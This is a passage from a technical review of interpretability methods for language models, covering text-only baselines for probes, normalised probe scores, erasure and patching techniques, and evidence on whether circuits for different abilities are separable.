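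The remedy is to train a similar classifier on the text alone. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes the usual method, which turns each text into a list with one number per vocabulary word. The number reflects how often the word occurs, scaled down for words found in most texts and up for rare ones. A logistic regression then learns a weight for each word, as a probe does for each activation.

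In Laubrock's experiment, the text-only classifier did better than the probes. He measured performance with d′, which is 0 at chance and rises as the two classes become easier to tell apart. On short chat messages, the probes had a median d′ of 1.35 and the text-only classifier 1.73. A probe on the average of the word vectors that enter the first layer scored 1.48, so the model's processing had not visibly made it easier for a linear classifier to tell who wrote the message.

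Words do not always explain a probe's success. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) trained a word-statistics classifier on the same kind of synthetic data as its probe, and the classifier did significantly worse than the probe on other datasets. A probe's score has to be compared with a text-only score from the same data, because 0.90 could be impressive on one dataset and trivial on another.

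### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, turns this comparison into a scale. The floor is the score that a chosen set of simple inputs already allows, such as word counts. The ceiling is the best score that the full input allows. The gap between them is the headroom, and the normalised score is the share of it that the probe recovers:

normalised score = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

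Suppose a probe scores 0.90 and the ceiling is 0.95. If the floor is 0.85, the probe covers 50% of the gap between floor and ceiling (0.05 of 0.10). If the floor is 0.50, it covers 89% (0.40 of 0.45).

For a numerical target T, such as a patient's age, and simple inputs O, Garg defines the floor as

floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

This is the share of the variation in T that the best possible predictor could explain from O alone. The formula for the ceiling is the same, but with the full input in place of O. For categories, such as frightened or calm, Garg uses accuracy instead.

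Headroom can shrink because the floor rises or because the ceiling falls. If every frightened patient wrote "scared", the floor would rise almost to the ceiling. Messages of only three words would lower the ceiling, because nobody could tell from them how the patient felt.

Garg shows why this matters with small transformers that estimate an overall effect from several studies. To weight the studies properly, a model must infer how much their true effects differ, which the input never states. A probe for the studies' combined precision, which depends on this hidden quantity, scored 0.64 on familiar data and 0.40 on data with noisier studies. The score fell because the new data contained less information about the target, although the drop made the model's representation seem to have deteriorated. The floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09 and the ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47, so the normalised score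 went from 0.78 to 0.82.

In that experiment, Garg could calculate the floor and ceiling exactly. For real text, the floor depends on what a particular classifier learns from the available examples, and a better classifier might raise it. The ceiling is usually unknown, so Garg sets it to 1, which lowers any positive normalised score. The two examples above would then recover 33% and 80% of the headroom instead of 50% and 89%.

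### Age, gender and education in role-played chats

Garg applied this method to the conversations that Chen and colleagues had released. For his floor, he used a classifier trained on single words, word pairs and short character strings, without a language model. The table shows accuracy for each attribute. The reading probes are those described above. The control probes, which Chen and colleagues used for steering, read the activations at the end of the user's last message. For the last column, Garg trained the floor classifier on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama-2-Chat's. The released data had no Llama-2-Chat conversations for education.

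| Attribute | Words alone | Reading probe | Control probe | Words alone, tested on the other model's chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Gender | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| Education | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 | no data |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

The word classifier did about as well as the reading probes, whose scores all fell within its 95% confidence intervals. It did almost equally well with the user's turns alone, so the clues were in what the role-played users wrote. Garg attributes the drop in the last column partly to the writing style of the model that produced the conversations. This explanation fits age and socioeconomic status better than gender. A classifier trained and tested on Llama-2-Chat's conversations scored only 0.77 for gender, so those conversations probably contained weaker clues to gender.

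Chen and colleagues anticipated the objection and pointed out that accuracy generally rose with depth, which suggested that the probes did more than pick up the raw text. But they read the activations at the end of an added sentence, and before the first layer that position holds only the word "is". Attention heads have to bring information there from the conversation, so accuracy would rise with depth even if the heads brought only telltale words.

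A test with real people was also inconclusive. After six turns of conversation with 19 participants, the probes' average accuracy for age, gender and education was 78%. All the participants had degrees, at least 17 were adults under 65, and 11 were women. Guessing "adult, college-educated woman" every time would have averaged at least 82%.

Garg concludes only that the published accuracies cannot establish whether the chatbot has a user model. The role-played users were meant to reveal their attributes, so a high score from words alone was to be expected. Chen and colleagues also changed the chatbot's answers by steering with their probes, which is a separate kind of evidence.

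### Places, Othello and truth

Garg also revisited three other well-known claims, and each partly held up. Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) reported that Llama 2 represents the coordinates of named places. Place names themselves contain clues to location, and a classifier using short strings of letters explained 61% of the variation for places around the world and 46% for places in the United States. The probes still explained 63% to 77% of the variation that remained. For places within New York City, the letter-based classifier scored 0.33, while the probes scored 0.22 on the smaller model and 0.36 on the larger. The city-level result could therefore come from borough names and street numbers.

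In the board game Othello, placing a disc can flip the opponent's discs. Li and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on sequences of moves and reported that probes could read the state of the board. Garg's floor accounted for who had placed each disc but not for the flips, and its accuracy was 0.80. A linear probe for whether a square was black, white or empty scored only 0.74. Nanda and colleagues (2023) had labelled the discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. With those labels, a linear probe scored 0.99 against a floor of 0.81 and recovered 92% of the headroom. A linear probe can therefore read the state of the board if the labels match how the model organises it.

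Garg checked this with conditional probing, which trains a classifier on the simple inputs and the activations together and measures how much better it does than one trained on the simple inputs alone. Adding the activations gave no gain when the discs were labelled black or white, but a gain of 18 percentage points when they were labelled as the player's own or the opponent's.

Marks and Tegmark (2023) claimed that a single direction in a model's activations separates true statements from false ones. For statements comparing two numbers, a classifier that used only the wording predicted the answer with an accuracy of 0.97 to 0.99, so a probe trained and tested on these statements may only be detecting wording. However, probes trained on these comparisons also classified Spanish–English translations with an accuracy of 0.97, while the wording classifier fell to chance. This is good evidence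 that the probes detect something beyond wording, but the direction did not transfer to every kind of statement. A probe trained on statements about cities had an accuracy of only 0.75 on their negations in one model and 0.37 in a larger one.

### Information the model does not use

Even a probe that scores far above the floor shows only that the activations contain the information, not that the model uses it. In Laubrock's study, probes separated human from AI newspaper articles well, with a median d′ of 2.66. But when he asked the models directly who had written each article, their answers were often near chance. One model, Qwen3 8B, had a d′ of −1.01 after its later training stages, meaning it leaned more towards "AI" for human articles than for AI ones. A model might still use such information for something else, such as matching a text's style when continuing it.

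*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap inside a model that judged statements true or false. The study used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into a few active directions, called features. Only about 12% of the features that mattered most to a truth probe were also among the features the model's answer was most sensitive to. Removing features from this overlap flipped 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on the number removed. Removing features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%.

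The most direct remedy is to erase the information and watch what the model does, a method introduced in *Amnesic Probing* (2020). Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, set out the steps:

1. Check that a probe can read the property.
2. Erase the property and check that a new probe fails.
3. Compare the damage with that from erasing the same number of random directions.
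4. Give the correct labels back and see whether performance recovers.

They applied the method to parts of speech in BERT, an older language model that predicted 94.1% of words correctly. A widely used erasure technique removed 765 directions from its activations and cut accuracy to 14.6%. Removing 765 random directions cut it even further, to 4.9%, so the drop was not evidence that BERT uses parts of speech. A more precise technique removed only 45 directions, one for each word class. Accuracy fell to 65.4%, compared with 93.9% when 45 random directions were removed, and giving back the correct labels raised it to 96.8%. This is strong evidence that BERT uses parts of speech to predict words.

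Erasing too little is just as misleading, and many researchers remove only the one direction a probe has found. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, illustrates the problem using a model that stores the same value y twice, as (y, y). If the probe reads the first copy, erasing its direction leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read the second copy perfectly. In small models that tracked brackets or counted digits, new probes recovered their original accuracy in every case Jiang checked. When Jiang then removed directions until no linear probe could beat chance, two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their relative accuracy, compared with less than 3% when he removed random directions. The single-direction test had made some of these representations look unused. Even the fuller test covers only what a linear probe can read, so a model might keep the same information in another form.

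### Subject, patient and register

These controls affect the three sub-skills differently. For subject, a word classifier usually scores well, because medical texts name drugs and organs. *Decodable But Not Detachable* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee, 2026) reports reading the academic subject of exam questions with more than 85% accuracy, but that score needs to be compared with the score of a classifier that uses only the text. A fairer test would train a probe on texts about some heart drugs and test it on texts about others, with no shared names or symptoms. If the word classifier fell to chance and the probe did not, the probe would have to be detecting the model's knowledge of the drugs.

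For patient modelling, researchers need texts in which the wording alone doesn't reveal the answer. The sentences "I was calm but my husband was frightened" and "I was frightened but my husband was calm" contain the same words, so counts of single words cannot show which writer is frightened. Counts of word pairs can, because only the first sentence contains "calm but", so the floor should include them or the test should vary the phrasing. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) reports that models also infer a user's gender or race from stereotyped topics, in some cases even after the user has stated a different identity. Testing a probe on conversations in which the topic suggests one identity and the user states another would show which of the two it tracks.

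Register is the hardest sub-skill to probe fairly. A hospital letter is formal because of its words and sentence patterns, so a good text-only classifier could recognise its register, leaving a probe almost no headroom even if the model represented register perfectly. Testing on a new kind of text, which supported the claim about truth, is also less reliable for register. Laubrock trained probes to tell AI writing from human writing in newspaper articles. On chat messages, the probes ranked the two the wrong way round, with a median d′ of about −0.5, because features typical of AI writing in the news were typical of human writing in the chats.

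A researcher could get around this by probing for register before it appears in the text, using the activations at the end of the patient's message to predict whether the doctor's reply will be formal. The word classifier would then have only the patient's message to work from, which should leave the probe some room to outperform it. Erasing what the probe finds would show whether the model uses it to choose between "query" and "question".

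## How to tell whether two circuits are separate

To find out whether medical knowledge and register have separate circuits, researchers have to locate each circuit, damage it and measure the effect on both abilities.

### Finding the parts that matter

Activation patching starts from two inputs that differ in one detail. For example, the patient might write that her father's cough turned out to be lung cancer, or that it turned out to be hay fever. The researchers choose a score for the answer, such as the log-probability of "frightening" minus that of "annoying". They then run the model on the lung cancer message, but give one neuron the activation it had on the hay fever message. If a is the original activation, a′ the replacement and M the score, then

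effect of the neuron = M(a′) − M(a)

A large drop means the neuron carries some of the difference between the messages through to the answer. The same test works for an attention head or a whole feed-forward block.

Every part needs its own run of the model on every pair of inputs, so a model with 350,208 neurons would need 350 million runs for 1,000 pairs. Attribution patching is a fast approximation:

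estimated effect = (a′ − a) × gradient of M at a

The gradient is the rate at which the score changes when the activation changes slightly. According to *AtP* (2024), two ordinary runs and one backward pass (the calculation that training uses to adjust the weights) give an estimate for every part of the network at once.

Attribution patching treats the score as a straight-line function of the activation. Suppose the score is M = a − 0.1a², where a is one neuron's activation and everything else is fixed. The activation is 4 on the lung cancer message and 1 on the hay fever message. Activation patching replaces the 4 with 1, which lowers the score from 2.4 to 0.9, an effect of −1.5. The gradient at 4 is only 0.2, so attribution patching estimates the effect as −3 × 0.2 = −0.6 and makes the neuron look much less important than it is.

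Errors like this can be large. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) found only a weak correlation between the two methods' scores (R² = 0.27), and attribution patching overestimated effects about twofold. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) traces most of the error to nonlinear operations later in the network, not to the patched part itself. It corrects the estimate by adding half the second derivative times the squared change in activation. In the example, this is ½ × (−0.2) × 9 = −0.9, which brings the estimate to the true −1.5. On Llama-3.1-8B, a version that applies the correction in five steps cut the error by up to 82%.

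Two other refinements matter for the evidence below. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) introduces EAP-IG, which averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs. RelP keeps a single backward pass but treats the network's nonlinear operations as fixed multipliers during that pass.

### Five measures of a circuit

A circuit is necessary for a task if ablating it (switching off its activations or replacing them) harms the task. It is sufficient if it can still do the task when researchers ablate everything else. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures both on a scale from 0 (the fully ablated model) to 1 (the intact model). A perfect circuit scores 1 on its own, and the rest of the network scores 0. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons came close to these scores on the grammar task of choosing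 "are" after "the parents" and "is" after "the parent".

However, a circuit that every task needs would also pass the necessity test. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) therefore adds two properties. One is consistency, which means that the same parts recur across examples of a task. Suppose three prompts have circuits made of neurons {1, 2, 3, 4}, {1, 2, 3, 5} and {1, 2, 6, 7}. Neurons 1, 2 and 3 appear in at least half of the prompts, so they form the task's circuit. They make up 75%, 75% and 50% of the individual circuits, an average reuse of 67%.

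Specificity means that ablating a task's own circuit lowers accuracy on that task more than ablating other tasks' circuits does. The specificity gap is the difference between these accuracy drops, in percentage points.

The Jaccard index measures how far two circuits overlap:

Jaccard index = number of parts in both circuits / number of parts in either circuit

Two circuits of 20 neurons each that share 10 have an index of 10/30, or 0.33. Identical circuits score 1, and circuits with no shared neurons score 0.

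### Damage in both directions

Suppose researchers find circuit A for naming the drug behind a symptom and circuit B for choosing words that fit the register. They ablate each circuit in turn and test both abilities each time. The table shows invented changes in accuracy, in percentage points.

| | Task A: name the drug | Task B: match the register |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate circuit A | −30 | −2 |
| Ablate circuit B | −3 | −25 |

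The specificity gap is 30 − 3 = 27 points for task A and 25 − 2 = 23 points for task B. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation. Davies, in *Double Dissociation*, traces the term to Hans-Lukas Teuber, who defined it in 1955 for patients with brain injuries. Two well-known patients had opposite memory problems. HM could repeat six digits but could not commit new events to long-term memory. KF learned new material normally but could recall only the first of two digits he heard.

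The top row of the table would be weak evidence of separate circuits on its own, because a single circuit that serves both tasks could produce the same result. For example, naming drugs might need 90% of the circuit's neurons and matching the register only half. Ablating 30% of the neurons would then harm drug naming and spare register matching, only because naming drugs is harder. Neuropsychologists call such a result a resource artefact.

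Frequency can have the same effect as difficulty. In *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, Bullinaria trained a small network on items that followed a rule and items that did not, showing some of them 20 times as often as others. As he removed more connections, the network tended to lose the rare and irregular items first. A language model might likewise lose rare drug names before stock phrases such as "thank you for your query", regardless of which connections were removed.

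The full table rules out a single shared resource. If both scores depended only on the remaining capacity, and neither improved as capacity fell, then ablating circuit A would have to leave less capacity than ablating circuit B, because it lowers the task A score more. But it would also have to leave more, because it lowers the task B score less, which is a contradiction. *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* proves this formally. The proof uses only comparisons within each task, so it doesn't matter whether a point of accuracy means the same for drugs as for register.

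Two circuits are not necessarily separate just because damaging one harms task A more and damaging the other harms task B more. For example, light damage might lower scores by 20 points on task A and 10 on task B, while heavy damage lowers them by 25 and 60. Heavy damage is worse for both tasks, so one circuit could explain both results. If a researcher had labelled the lightly damaged parts "circuit A" and the heavily damaged parts "circuit B", the specificity gaps would be −5 for task A and 50 for task B. The average of 22.5 looks impressive, even though task A fails the test.

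Even a proper double dissociation doesn't prove that each task has its own module. Davies describes a system in which both tasks use the same two modules, but each relies more heavily on a different one. Bullinaria discusses David Plaut's model of reading, which behaved similarly. Cutting the connections from its spelling units mainly harmed its reading of abstract words, while cutting the connections to a set of units that cleaned up word meanings mainly harmed its reading of concrete words. Both kinds of word used both sets of connections, to different degrees.

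This limit matters less for separability, which doesn't require distinct modules. The first table shows that the two abilities are separable under the ablations tested, but larger ablations might not separate them as cleanly, and medicine and register might still share some neurons.

### The control with random damage

Researchers have to compare the damage from ablating a circuit with the damage from a random ablation of the same size, as they do when they erase directions. In *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026), removing six random layers from a small 24-layer transformer multiplied its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by about 640,000. Without a random comparison, almost any six layers would have seemed essential to the model's medical ability.

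Li and Subramani build the comparison into their measure of necessity:

necessity = (accuracy after random ablation − accuracy after circuit ablation) / accuracy of the intact model

If a model scores 90% intact, 80% after random ablation and 35% after ablation of the circuit, the circuit's necessity is (80 − 35)/90, or 0.5. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports a clear case of necessity in models given extra training to concentrate a circuit into fewer connections. Median accuracy was 0.52 after cutting the circuit for one task and 0.98 after cutting the same number of random connections.

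A fair control also has to match the type of component, because a feed-forward block does far more computation than one attention head. It should use several random draws. Bullinaria found that in small networks a single unit could matter so much that random damage produced convincing double dissociations, but these disappeared in larger networks.

The replacement value can affect the result too. Researchers may set an activation to zero, to its average or to its value on the altered input. A part may never output zero in ordinary use, so setting it to zero can give later layers inputs they don't normally receive. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) therefore treats such damage as a stress test of the model, not as a description of what the part normally does. In *Circuit Condensation*, some circuits worked when the other parts were set to their values on the altered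 input, but scored zero when those parts were set to their averages.

### Six tasks at two levels of detail

Li and Subramani applied these measures to five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, with up to 4 billion parameters. The six tasks were two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, choosing which of two names completes a sentence, finding an object's colour in a passage, and two sets of science exam questions (ARC Easy and ARC Challenge).

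For each task, the researchers took 1,000 prompts and paired each with an altered version that had a different answer. They used EAP-IG and RelP to score every part of the network and kept the top 10% for each prompt. The parts kept for at least half of the prompts formed the task's circuit. They then set the circuit's activations to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new prompts.

They did all of this at two levels of detail. In one version, the parts were attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks, with 234 to 1,188 per model. In the other, the parts were the individual neurons inside the blocks, with 229,376 to 350,208 per model. The table gives the median reuse and the average necessity and specificity gap.

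| Parts | Method | Reuse | Necessity | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
| Heads and blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and blocks are consistent across prompts but not specific to one task. Ablating the circuit for science questions harms addition about as much as ablating the circuit for addition does. Circuits of neurons are specific to a task, but most of the neurons that matter for one prompt don't matter for most others. Both patterns held when the researchers replaced activations with averages instead of zeros.

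The lack of specificity in heads and blocks is partly due to the size of the circuits. Each Gemma model has 26 feed-forward blocks, and a typical EAP-IG circuit contains more than 20 of them. Two circuits that each contain 22 blocks must share at least 18, whatever the tasks. Switching off 22 blocks would also ruin almost any ability, and if two ablations both ruin a task, nobody can tell which was more specific to it. Too few blocks remain outside the circuit to make up a matching set for the random control.

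These problems are less severe in the Llama and Qwen models, where attention heads make up more than half of each EAP-IG circuit. Their circuits still overlap substantially, and their average specificity gaps ranged only from −0.6 to 2.7 points. RelP's larger average gap came entirely from the two Gemma models, which had gaps of about 13 points each. RelP's necessity was also low, meaning that ablating its circuits did little more harm than ablating random parts.

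When Li and Subramani ablated only the heads and blocks that belonged to addition's circuit and not to another task's, the model lost 95% of its accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. For each of the other five tasks, ablating the parts outside the shared core harmed other tasks about as much as the task itself, or more.

The neuron results are better evidence of separation, though the circuits differ greatly in size. In Gemma 2 2B, the EAP-IG circuit for ARC Challenge has about 170 neurons and the one for finding colours has about 6,900. Each of these tasks lost between 55% and 72% of its accuracy when its own circuit was ablated, and 26% to 31% on average when another task's circuit was ablated. Size might explain the result for colours but not the one for ARC Challenge, whose circuit is the smallest of the six. Since ablating another task's circuit also reduces accuracy, a developer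 who removed one of these abilities could expect to harm the others noticeably.

Two tasks showed no such effect in that model. The model scored close to chance on true-or-false logic even before ablation, so ablation could not lower its accuracy much. Ablating the neuron circuit for completing sentences with names did not change accuracy, which fits earlier research that traced this ability in a smaller model to attention heads.

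A reuse of 3.9% is more substantial than it looks. For each prompt, the top 10% of a model's neurons is more than 20,000 neurons, many of which probably contribute very little. If each prompt's 10% were chosen at random, almost no neuron would appear in half of the prompts. The few that recurred were enough to cause large drops in accuracy. Still, neurons recurred much less than heads and blocks at every circuit size the researchers tried.

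Experiments that restore neurons give similar results to those that remove them. *Weight Patching* (2026) identified 2,000 neurons for each of six instruction-following tasks and restored them in a model that lacked the ability. Each set usually helped most on the task it came from but also helped somewhat on others.

Sparse autoencoder features behaved much like neurons in Gemma 2 2B, the only model in which Li and Subramani tested them, even though researchers train these features to represent recognisable concepts. Average reuse was 17.3%, against 9.4% for neurons, and most of the improvement came from addition. The average specificity gap was 28.3% of the intact model's accuracy, against 29.7% for neurons. The main advantage of the feature circuits was that they had about a tenth as many parts as the neuron circuits.

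### Different methods find different circuits

EAP-IG and RelP often give different circuits for the same task in the same model. Their circuits had an average Jaccard index of 0.23 for heads and blocks and 0.16 for neurons. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped more, with an average index of 0.56 for heads and blocks, so changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did.

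Smaller choices about the method or the prompts can also change which circuit is found. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), the researchers changed how one method combined scores across prompts and which replacement activations it used on a number-comparison task. The new circuit had an index of just 0.086 with their reference circuit. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that different sentence templates for the same task activate distinct circuits. If all the medical prompts were questions and all the register prompts were letters, the circuits for medicine and register could therefore differ because of the format rather than the skill.

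Low overlap doesn't always mean that the model has two ways of doing a task. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared circuits found for one task from inputs of differing frequency, and isolated the connections they shared. In the smallest model, the shared connections alone kept 71% of the full circuit's accuracy, and the connections specific to one frequency range scored zero on their own. In a model with 1.4 billion parameters, however, the shared connections kept only 14%, so a larger model may also need the connections that differ between circuits.

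Calling two sub-skills "separate" therefore has no definite meaning until a researcher names the unit and the method. The same six tasks look almost inseparable when the units are heads and blocks, and fairly separate when they are neurons. A complete claim would be that setting the medical circuit's neurons to zero, with neurons chosen by EAP-IG from the top 10%, lowers scores on drug questions by 30 points and on register by 2, and that the register circuit shows the reverse pattern.

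The unit should also fit the intended use. A developer who plans to edit a whole feed-forward block needs to know what else that block supports. Overlap between blocks matters less to someone who steers along a direction.

### Shared parts as useful reuse

Li and Subramani suggest that circuits may lack specificity without being flawed, because training might lead a model to develop general operations, such as finding the relevant word in a prompt, that serve many tasks and help it generalise. When writing the doctor's reply, the model could use one such operation to find "lisinopril" in the patient's message and again to find signs of her fear. Ablating that operation would make both the medicine and the patient modelling worse, although the two draw on different information.

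Their closest look at shared parts gives this idea some support. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 parts: 14 feed-forward blocks and three attention heads. One head directed 74% of its attention to the body of the prompt, concentrating on the digits in addition problems, "true" and "false" in logic problems, and the names in sentences about people. This looks like a general way of finding what a task is about. Another head directed 76% of its attention to the marker at the start of the text, which is harder to interpret as a shared skill.

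The 14 blocks make up most of the overlap and remain unexplained. They might perform a useful common operation, or they might contain separate features for separate tasks, stored in different neurons or in different directions. Neurons are much more task-specific than blocks, so the second explanation is plausible for at least some blocks. In that case, a shared block would be only weak evidence that tasks share a method or that a model could combine familiar skills in a new setting.

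Researchers need to know what a part does in each task, as well as how much harm its removal causes, to distinguish useful reuse from shared storage. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) proposes keeping the facts in a prompt fixed, changing only the task, and checking whether the same head responds to different facts or affects later parts differently. In the forum example, the model would read the same message twice, once to name the cause of the cough and once to judge how frightened the patient is. A head that responded to the tablets in the first task and the father's death in the second would be a shared part with two uses, a difference that ablation alone would not reveal.

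## Language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning

Researchers have also asked whether broad abilities, such as using grammar, calculating or understanding people, rely on different neurons. In the doctor's reply, judging that the patient is frightened is closest to social reasoning, while choosing the word "query" is closer to language.

*Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), an early study, examined the parts of two older models, T5 and Switch Transformer, that read the input. It measured how well each neuron alone predicted the answers to 576 problems with two possible answers, covering word senses, facts and tasks such as judging sentiment. The best neurons for one problem tended to be among the best for others of the same kind. Adding noise to about 3% of T5's neuron groups, chosen for their value on such tasks, reduced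 its accuracy to that of random guessing. The groups settled into their roles after about 15% of training, and individual neurons after about 75%. Both models learned to fill gaps in text, so the study is only indirect evidence about models trained to predict the next token.

### Forty-six tasks in six models

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) compares 46 tasks from four domains that neuroscientists associate with different networks in the human brain. The language tasks include choosing "stand" after "the actresses". Formal reasoning covers arithmetic, logic and computer code. Physical reasoning includes predicting whether a rubber duck will float, and social reasoning includes inferring how someone feels after winning a competition. Every problem has two versions with different correct answers, such as "Ali just won the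 competition" and "Ali just lost the competition".

The researchers used six instruction-tuned models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. For each task, they scored all the feed-forward neurons by attribution patching and kept the 0.1% that most supported the correct answer (1,311 to 2,523 neurons). They then measured the overlap between every pair of tasks with the Jaccard index, which averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains.

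In a model with two million neurons, these averages mean that two tasks with 2,000 neurons each share about 460 if they belong to the same domain and about 120 if they don't. Two random sets of that size would share about two. Different domains therefore rely on mostly different neurons, but they share far more than they would by chance.

Grouping the tasks by neuron overlap alone nearly recovered the four domains, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78 (0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match). The domains differed much more in which neurons they used than in which layers those neurons were in. Neurons for all four domains were concentrated in the same middle and late layers, although language also had many in the early layers.

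To check that the neurons matter, Han and colleagues altered the neurons found for one task while the model did a different task. They gave those neurons the activations they would have had on the other version of the problem. If the neurons found for addition also help with multiplication, this should push the model towards the wrong product. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when both tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they came from different domains. The table gives the drop in accuracy for each domain, in percentage points.

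| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Drop when ablating same-domain neurons | Drop when ablating other domains' neurons | Drop its neurons cause in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.2 | 4.1 |
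| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 3.7 | 2.0 |

The average drop of 25.9 points mostly reflects formal reasoning, which accounts for 380 of the 580 same-domain pairings. If each domain counts equally, the average is 19.1 points.

Language is the most clearly separate of the four domains, and social reasoning, the closest to patient modelling, is the least. Disabling the neurons for one social task lowered accuracy on other social tasks by only 7.9 points, about twice the drop from disabling other domains' neurons. The difference between damage within and across domains was not statistically significant in either direction. One reason may be that the social tasks are so varied. They include recognising emotions, working out who is whose boss and judging whether an act is moral, and a model could have a well-defined mechanism for emotions that contributes little to the other tasks.

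### Misleading neurons and removing them

Giving neurons the activations from the opposite version of a problem supplies false information as well as removing information, so the resulting drop overstates how much the model needs those neurons. Han and colleagues also set the neurons to their average activations in one of the six models, Qwen2.5-32B. This reduced the within-domain drop from 32.9 to 8.0 points for formal reasoning, from 19.6 to 6.2 for language, from 14.9 to 1.8 for physical reasoning and from 5.6 to 1.9 for social reasoning. These drops were still larger than the cross-domain drops, but the model could do most of the tasks without what these neurons normally contribute.

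Removing an ability more thoroughly would require ablating more neurons, which does more damage to other abilities. When the researchers went back to supplying false activations and raised the share of neurons from 0.1% to 5%, the average drop in Qwen2.5-32B rose from 18.3 to 43.0 points within domains and from about 2 to 16.6 points across domains. The experiment is good evidence that the most influential neurons differ between domains, but weaker evidence that a developer could delete a whole domain and leave the others intact.

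### GPT-2 and the wording of the prompts

Tasks in the same domain also use similar words. Social problems mention people and feelings, while physical problems mention objects and materials, so the neuron overlap might reflect vocabulary rather than reasoning.

Han and colleagues ran the same analysis on GPT-2, an early model with 124 million parameters. It solved both versions of 77% of the language problems, but of only 3% of the formal, 5% of the physical and 9% of the social ones. Guessing would give 25%, and GPT-2 did worse than that on the non-language problems because it usually preferred the same answer for both versions. Its within-domain overlap was 2.7 times its cross-domain overlap, and this ratio fell to 1.6 without the language tasks. In the six large models the ratio ranged from 3.5 to 5.9. The prompts alone therefore don't produce the full pattern in every model.

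This comparison is less informative than it seems. GPT-2 mostly responded the same way to both versions of a problem. Attribution patching relies on the difference between them, so it might have found little structure in GPT-2's reasoning tasks however the neurons were organised. GPT-2 also differs from the other models in size and training. A better test would follow one large model through training, from before it could solve the tasks until after.

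The researchers also grouped the tasks by the similarity of their prompts. These groups matched the four domains less closely than the groups based on neuron overlap, which scored 0.78. The match was 0.12 when similarity was measured with word counts, 0.36 with averaged word vectors, 0.39 with a network that represents the meaning of whole sentences, and 0.04 with Qwen's own input vectors. In a regression that controlled for prompt similarity, tasks in the same domain still shared more neurons, but the coefficient for sharing a domain was 0.14 when the control was sentence meaning, compared with 0.38 to 0.47 for the other three measures. Similar meaning may therefore explain part of the pattern, though not all of it.

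The form of the answer could also affect the results, because the researchers measured each neuron's influence at the last token before the model produces the answer. Most arithmetic problems require a number, and seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template, with two worked examples and a short label to fill in. Some shared neurons may handle numbers or labels in general. Three social tasks also use a template with two worked examples, which might help to explain why physical reasoning overlaps most with other domains. Asking yes-or-no questions in every domain would remove the difference in answer form.

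### No single circuit for language

*Are Formal and Functional Linguistic Mechanisms Dissociated in Language Models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2026) reached a more mixed conclusion. Its "formal" tasks concern the form of language, not formal reasoning. They include matching verbs to subjects, forming plurals of invented words and completing "roses are a type of". Its "functional" tasks use language for some other purpose, such as remembering which box holds an apple, comparing years or naming a capital city.

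The researchers studied five pretrained models with 2 to 8 billion parameters and no instruction tuning. They built circuits from the connections between attention heads and feed-forward blocks. For each task, they added the most important connections until the circuit recovered at least 85% of the model's performance.

Language circuits overlapped little with each other, whereas in a model with one network for language they should overlap heavily with each other and little with functional circuits. The median Jaccard index was 0.15 for pairs of language tasks and 0.11 for both pairs of functional tasks and mixed pairs. The largest overlap, 0.43, was between naming a country's capital and naming a capital's country. Every circuit included all the feed-forward blocks, much as Li and Subramani found. Removing the connections common to all tasks lowered the median overlap only from 0.11 to 0.10.

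Hanna and colleagues then asked whether one task's circuit could do another task. They ran the model on a normal input while setting everything outside the circuit to its values on an altered input, and calculated

faithfulness = (circuit's score − score on the altered input) / (intact model's score − score on the altered input)

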